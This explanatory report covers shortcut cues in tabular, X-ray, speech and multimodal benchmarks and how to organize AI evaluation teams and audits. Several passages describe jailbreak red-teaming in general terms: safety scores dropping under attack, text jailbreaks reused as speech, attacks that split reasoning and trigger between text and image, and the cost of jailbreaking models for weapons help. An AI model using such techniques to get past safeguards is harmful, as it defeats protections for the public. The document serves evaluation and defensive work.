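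The imbalance probably affects the other rows too. A model that relies on the planted column will answer "no" for nearly everyone after the reversal, so its accuracy will be close to the share of cases where "no" is correct. In the census data, about 76 percent of people earn $50,000 or less, so a completely misled model would score about 0.76, as well as any of these three models did. If most of the law students are positive cases, the same mistake would produce a score like 0.21. The heart data is more informative because its two classes are similar in size. TabPFN resisted the cue much better than the others there, though this is only one dataset of 303 patients.

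### Multimodal models that ignore the picture

Large multimodal models can have the same weakness as the old language-inference models, because the wording of a question about a picture may reveal the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six benchmarks. The models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the pictures or videos.

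Some of the score a model keeps without images comes from lucky guesses. On a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 percent with images and 43.9 percent without, so it kept 67 percent of its score. Guessing alone would score 20 percent, and GPT-5.1 kept only 52 percent of its score above that level.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist. Like the result from Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, this shows that the questions contain cues but not that the multimodal models use them.

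As a remedy, they propose discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, this removed 74 to 77 percent of three benchmarks. These percentages don't measure how many questions contain cues, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly. With five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of questions. The filter also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent, worse than guessing, on what remained of a microscopy benchmark.

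The loss without images varies a lot between studies:

- In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 53.9 to 36.5 percent on medical questions with a 25 percent chance level, so it lost most of its advantage over guessing.
- In *VMMU* (2025), commercial models lost 21.27 points on Vietnamese exam questions but still averaged 51.47 percent, about twice the chance level. The study attributes this to ordinary test-taking, such as ruling out options.
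- *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that removing the picture did less harm than removing the question for every model but one.

Removing the picture can also understate how much a model uses it. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.4 percent from the answer options alone. Adding the question text gained 25.2 points, adding the image instead gained 16.5, and adding both gained 36.6. The image therefore added only 11.4 points when the model already had the text, presumably because some of the information is in both. In *JMed48k* (2026), removing the image changed whether the answer was correct on 16.3 percent of questions, but average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

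Swapping the image is a better test of what a model does when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. The new patient had either the same finding status as the first or the opposite. A model that reads the X-ray should change its answer mainly when the status is opposite. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that changed.

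| Model | Same status | Opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Three of the five models used the X-ray, though they kept about half of their answers when the correct answer had reversed. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. All five models take images and text, so the data type can't explain why some ignored the X-ray. Medical training alone can't explain it either, because MedGemma is also a medical model and did use the X-ray.

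### What the cases have in common

The older cases suggest that shortcut cues come from how people collected the data, that their form depends on the data type, and that researchers expose them by removing or changing them.

| Case | Cue | Where it came from | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | Hospital | Unequal pneumonia rates | New hospital | AUC 0.931 → 0.815 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Markers, positioning | Separate sources for infected and uninfected patients | New hospitals, swapped markers | Half of performance lost |
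| Sentence pairs | Wording of one sentence | Crowd workers' habits | Examples where wording alone fails | Accuracy 86.5% → 72.7% |
| Sentence pairs | Shared words | Too few counterexamples | Examples where the cue misleads | Mostly below 10% |
| Fake speech | Length of silence | Software developers' trimming | Trimmed recordings | Error 7.35% → 35.32% |
| Civil war tables | Leaked information | Errors in preparing data | Corrected analysis | Advantage of complex models gone |
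| Sepsis records | Antibiotics (suspected) | Doctors' decisions | No removal test | Unknown |

The sepsis case fits the first part of the pattern least well, because an antibiotic order is a real part of a patient's care and would be in the records however carefully anyone collected them. Answering without a picture also isn't always a fault of the data or the model. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, includes questions where the text provides most of the answer and the picture is supplementary.

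Data type affects how easily someone can remove a cue more than it affects the cue's form. Müller and colleagues' simplest detector received a single number, the length of a silence, which amounts to a table with one column. A hospital's name could be a column too. Someone can delete a column in one step, but the features that identify a hospital can be spread over a whole X-ray. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks could still use differences between the sources of COVID-19 X-rays after the images were cropped to the lungs.

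The tests are similar across data types, but each test measures something different. Training a model on the cue alone shows whether the data contain a shortcut. Removing the cue from the test data shows how much a trained model's score depends on it, and swapping the cue shows whether the model's answers change with it. When all three are called "shortcut tests", readers can easily mistake a problem with the benchmark for a problem with the model.

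These cases are poor evidence on training method, because nearly all the older models learned the same way, by predicting labels from inputs. The shortcuts appear in every data type, as gradient starvation would lead us to expect. But without matching cases of models trained differently, we can't tell whether another objective would have avoided the shortcuts.

### What incident records can add

Incident records cover more systems than case studies do. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has a classification that records each system's goal, its method and the technical failure behind the incident. In principle, researchers could sort the failures by data type and method to look for clusters.

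Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, who designed the classification, acknowledge that the three fields are not equally reliable. Outsiders nearly always know what a system was for and can often find out what technology it used, but experts usually have to infer why it failed. The suspected cause of the sepsis model's failure would be one such inference.

A correct entry may still leave out important details. Zech and colleagues trained all their networks for the same goal with the same method, but some relied heavily on which hospital an X-ray came from and others hardly did, depending on how pneumonia cases were split between hospitals in the training data. Companies rarely disclose such details. Readers also can't tell a model's training stages from a label such as "transformer".

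Reporting is also selective. Journalists are more likely to notice a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error than a slightly worse credit score. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of leakage is similarly limited because it covers only fields where somebody had already looked for errors, and they call their count a lower bound.

Finally, the records don't include the systems that worked. Suppose there are 1,000 face recognition systems and 10,000 loan models, and 5 percent of each fail seriously. If the public hears about 40 percent of the face recognition failures and 2 percent of the loan failures, the database will contain 20 incidents with images and 10 with tables. Face recognition would seem twice as dangerous from the raw counts, and 20 times as dangerous per system, although both kinds of system fail at the same rate.

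## How to organize evaluation expertise

Evidence about the causes of failure is a better guide for assigning testers than incident counts, which could easily lead an organization to put too many testers on face recognition and too few on loan models. Most institutions group their work by type of system or by threat, while benchmarks still tend to cover one modality each.

### How institutions divide the work now

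In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks first by type of system. Predictive AI covers models that classify or forecast, and generative AI covers models that produce text, images or other content. Some attacks, such as poisoning (tampering with training data), appear under both. Evasion (fooling a deployed model with adversarial examples) appears only under predictive AI, and misuse (getting around a developer's restrictions) appears only under generative AI. According to Cisco, whose staff helped write the 2025 edition, the previous edition focused on predictive AI and gave generative AI only preliminary treatment.

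This comes close to a division by training method, because predictive models rarely have refusals to bypass. But the border is blurred. Generative models can also do predictive tasks, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and the diffusion-based classifiers that Li and colleagues tested would fit in either half. The taxonomy also leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so a testing team built around it would have nobody assigned to check whether a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise hospitals.

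MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with countermeasures. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created it because traditional cybersecurity models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 and 42 for that November. At that rate, a team with one specialist per technique would soon be out of date. More usefully for planning, ATLAS now labels each technique by how much evidence there is for its use. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting.

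Modality matters most in benchmarks. RobustBench ranks image classifiers, TableShift covers only tables, and Speech Robust Bench covers only speech. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, is a partial exception because it uses the same hazard categories and grading rules for typed requests with and without a picture. Its main measure is the "resilience gap", the number of percentage points by which a model's safety score drops under attack. None of the 39 models MLCommons tested was as safe under attack as in ordinary use.

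Shared grading makes the gaps easier to compare, but not fully comparable. MLCommons takes its ordinary-use prompts for text and for text with pictures from different sets, so a larger gap for pictures could come from the difference in prompts. Also, if a model is already unsafe half the time, its safety score can't fall by more than 50 points, which could make a poor model look resilient.

Government institutes organize mainly by threat. CAISI, a US research unit that reports to the director of NIST, has six teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists six areas of risk in *Our Research Agenda*: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other AISI groups serve all of these areas. One checks the institute's measurements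 and statistics, and another makes sure tests bring out everything a model can do. AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes three sub-teams, for misalignment, misuse and control measures, which share methods and tools. Neither institute lists a team for images or audio.

Organizing by threat can leave some modalities untested. When UK AISI wrote its agenda, its criminal misuse tests covered only typed requests and answers, although it planned to add audio, images and video because criminals could use them for impersonation. In February 2026 it announced a voice security partnership with ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, which brought in some of this expertise from outside. A team that tests only text would also miss attacks split between channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns of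 such attacks, which could, for example, put the reasoning in text and the trigger in an image.

### Evaluators with different habits

Evaluators also differ in what they count as evidence. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six groups by goals, methods and research culture. A few belong to more than one group.

| Group | Papers | Main purpose | Typical evidence |
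|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Compare systems | Average scores on fixed tasks |
| Exploratory | 18 | Understand behaviour | Tests of a specific hypothesis |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Understand abilities | Estimates of an underlying skill, often using methods from psychology |
| Evals | 13 | Find or rule out dangers | Worst cases, often found by attacking the system |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 10 | Guarantee reliability | Limits on how badly a system can behave |
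| Real-world impact | 4 | Compare effects on people | Trials with human users |

The counts don't show how common each group is in the field, because Burden and colleagues deliberately chose papers that differed from one another.

These habits can produce reports that seem to conflict. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand. A benchmarking team that tries 1,000 requests will probably report that the chatbot is safe about 99.9 percent of the time. An evals team that makes 5,000 independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one harmful answer, and will report that the safeguards can fail. Both teams are right, but a manager who reads only their conclusions may think one made a mistake. Differences in vocabulary add to the confusion. Burden and colleagues point out that developers use the term "capability evaluations" for deciding whether a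 system is safe to release, while companies that buy AI use it for checking whether a system can do a job.

Some of the groups specialize in particular kinds of system. In the survey, evals papers dealt almost exclusively with language models, and TEVV papers mostly with robots, self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment. These specialties have historical causes. Evals, for instance, developed largely in response to the risks of language models, so their absence elsewhere doesn't show that they would fail there. If an organization divides its testers by modality, those who work on X-rays or loans may never learn how to attack a system interactively.

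Burden and colleagues recommend combining methods from several groups where appropriate. They found that developers of general-purpose models commonly combine benchmarking with evals, but that other combinations were relatively uncommon. They did not study how to organize the people who use these methods.

### Four ways to divide a team

None of these sources measures whether one team structure finds more failures than another, so the comparison below is an inference from the experiments on models and the institutes' descriptions of their work.

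| Arrangement | Skills it keeps together | Failures it could miss | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By modality | Signal processing, input encoding, knowledge of one kind of data | Attacks split between channels; refusals that work in text but not in speech | Attacks and defences carry over within a modality but not between modalities |
| By training method | Knowledge of training objectives and safety training | Shortcuts that come from data collection | The same change in training has the same effect in every modality |
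| By failure or threat | Subject knowledge, such as biology or fraud | Failures that nobody listed; untested channels | Realistic tests need deep subject knowledge, and results for one threat don't predict results for another |
| Shared core with modality specialists | Statistics, experimental design, attack methods | Details of the data, if the core consults specialists too late | Methods carry over, but their settings don't |

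**Modality teams** make the least sense for models that take several kinds of input. In the jailbreak tests by Hughes and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than whether the input was text or images. Separate text, image and audio teams would each test only one kind of input, but *Omni-SafetyBench* found that safety scores were lowest when inputs were combined. Modality teams make more sense for tables, where attacks have to follow rules that don't apply to photographs.

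**Training-method teams** would be well suited to explaining the CivilComments result, where changing only the objective made a large difference. But they would be poorly suited to explaining the pneumonia detectors' reliance on the hospital, which came from the data. Also, outside testers often don't know how a developer trained a model, so they couldn't tell which team should test it.

**Threat teams** work well when only an expert can recognise a dangerous answer. AISI uses teams of cyber and AI specialists to probe models by hand. It reports that this simulates a sophisticated attacker better than its automated tests do, but there are no published figures to support this. The weak correlations between OpenAI's alignment tests also support using separate tests for separate failures. However, a team organized around attackers may overlook failures that no attacker caused, such as a model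 failing because a hospital bought new scanners.

**A shared core** fits the experiments best, because attack methods often carry over to a new kind of data but their settings, such as the maximum size of each change, do not. No source recommends this exact arrangement. AISI's structure is the closest, although its specialists are divided by threat rather than by data type.

The main danger of a shared core is that its members assume their own field's habits apply everywhere. UK AISI's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* calls for hands-on research experience with language models and lists experience attacking other kinds of system as a bonus. Those criteria are sensible for testing chatbots, but a core hired entirely this way might test a credit model with input changes that no loan applicant could make.

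To compare the arrangements, researchers could plant known faults in a set of models, much as Liu and colleagues planted a misleading column in tables, and randomly assign evaluators to teams with different structures. They could then count the faults each team found per week of work. The teams would need the same mix of people, since otherwise a better result might come from better evaluators.

### Which skills carry over

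"Image expertise" covers several skills that one person seldom has. A radiologist can label X-rays but not satellite photographs, and may know nothing about adversarial attacks. Someone who designs attacks on image classifiers may be unable to tell pneumonia from a healthy lung. Asking which skills carry over is therefore more useful than asking which people do.

Expertise in statistics and experimental design carries over best between data types. If a system passes 300 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent, because a system that failed 1 percent of the time would pass them all only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The same calculation applies to spoken requests, X-rays and loan applications. But 300 rewordings of one request are not independent tests, and neither are 300 X-rays of 40 patients. Statisticians know to ask whether tests are independent,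 but they need someone familiar with the data to tell them.

In threat modelling, an evaluator works out who might attack a system, why, and with what resources. These questions apply to every system, but the answers depend on what the system is for. Loan applicants have an obvious reason to fool a credit model, whereas few patients want a wrong diagnosis.

Skill in attack optimization carries over partly between kinds of data. The search methods are similar, but the evaluator has to choose a fair limit on the attacker for each kind. Money might provide a common scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Evaluators could also estimate the cost of a spoken jailbreak or a change to a loan application,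 though attacks that cost the same could do different amounts of harm.

Knowledge of safety training helps an evaluator guess where refusals might be missing in any modality, but only if the model has had such training.

Knowing how data is collected involves both a general habit and facts specific to each type of data. The habit is asking whether positive and negative examples came from different places, which would have helped with both the COVID-19 X-rays and the fake speech recordings. An evaluator of speech data also needs to know how speech software treats silence, but that knowledge doesn't help with X-rays.

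Expertise in signal processing carries over between audio and images more than it does to text or tables, because recordings and pictures both have noise, compression and differences between devices. Expertise in domain labelling, which means deciding what the correct answer is, depends on the subject and hardly carries over, even between subjects that use the same type of data.

### Six evaluators and three systems

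Suppose six evaluators, each with two skills, have to test a chest X-ray classifier, a credit model and a voice assistant built on an omni-model.

| Evaluator | Skills | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Experimental design, threat modelling | All three |
| Attack researcher | Attack optimization, safety training | All three |
| Signal-processing engineer | Audio, medical images | Voice assistant, X-ray classifier |
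| Linguist | Speech data collection, judging spoken answers | Voice assistant |
| Radiologist | X-ray data collection, labelling X-rays | X-ray classifier |
| Credit analyst | Loan data collection, judging credit risk | Credit model |

Together they have all 12 skills that the three systems require. The voice assistant needs seven of these skills, the X-ray classifier six and the credit model five. Three separate teams with the same coverage would need ten people (four, three and three), because each team would need its own statistics, threat modelling and attack skills.

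Sharing people also causes delays. If each system needs four weeks of statistical work, one statistician will take 12 weeks to cover all three systems, while three working in parallel would finish in four. An organization with urgent deadlines might reasonably accept some duplication. The calculation also assumes that one attack researcher can work well on all three systems, which is doubtful for the credit model without a lot of help from the analyst.

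Several tests can follow the same design:

| Test | Voice assistant | X-ray classifier | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source of data | New accents, rooms and microphones | A new hospital | A new region or year |
| Remove or swap a suspected cue | Background sounds | Side markers on the X-ray | A suspicious column |
| Search for an attack | Typed and spoken jailbreaks | Small changes to pixels | Changes an applicant could afford |
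| Check refusals across inputs | Text, speech, images and combinations | Not applicable | Not applicable |

For the voice assistant, the attack researcher can start with text jailbreaks, since many also work when read aloud, and then refine them using the model's spoken answers. The engineer checks that the audio is clear enough for the model to understand. The linguist decides whether a harmless answer is a refusal or a response to a misheard request.

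For the X-ray classifier, the statistician should measure performance within each hospital as well as overall, to catch the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. The radiologist is needed to suggest other possible cues. For example, if a hospital uses portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, the type of scanner could reveal the diagnosis. If time runs short, the search for small pixel changes is probably the test to postpone, because few people have both the motive and the access to make them.

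The team needs the credit analyst for the attack test, because only someone who understands lending can tell whether an applicant could make a particular change and whether that change would make the applicant a better risk. The team also needs the analyst to test for distribution shift. Unlabelled applications can't reveal concept shift, so this test requires recent repayment records. Defaults can take months or years to appear, so the team should start collecting these records before it starts most of the other tests.

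### What the new audit laws require

Audit laws will increase demand for evaluators, but more for some skills than others. In July 2026 Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

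The auditor has to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and report any material deviations. Much of this work requires people who know how to examine documents and procedures. Cooley also expects AI auditors to check whether safeguards work, which requires technical testing. The standards that the new profession adopts may determine how much testing auditors do themselves and how much they rely on the developer's results.

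Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* favours expertise in threats because it focuses on catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the dangers it lists is expert-level help with making chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing a model, developers must also publish a report listing its output modalities and supported languages. An auditor could compare that list with the developer's risk assessments to see whether anyone had tested each modality and language, although the law doesn't seem to require this comparison.

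Of the three systems in the staffing example, only the voice assistant is likely to be affected, and the duty would fall on the developer of the underlying model. Laws about particular uses of AI are more likely to create work for the radiologist and the credit analyst. Cooley cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires assessments of certain high-risk systems, and Vietnam's AI law, which requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

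It isn't clear who will do the Illinois audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. A shortage of qualified people would be a reason to share attack researchers and statisticians between audits. But auditors must be free of specified conflicts of interest, and many of the people who know the AI models best have worked for the companies that make them.
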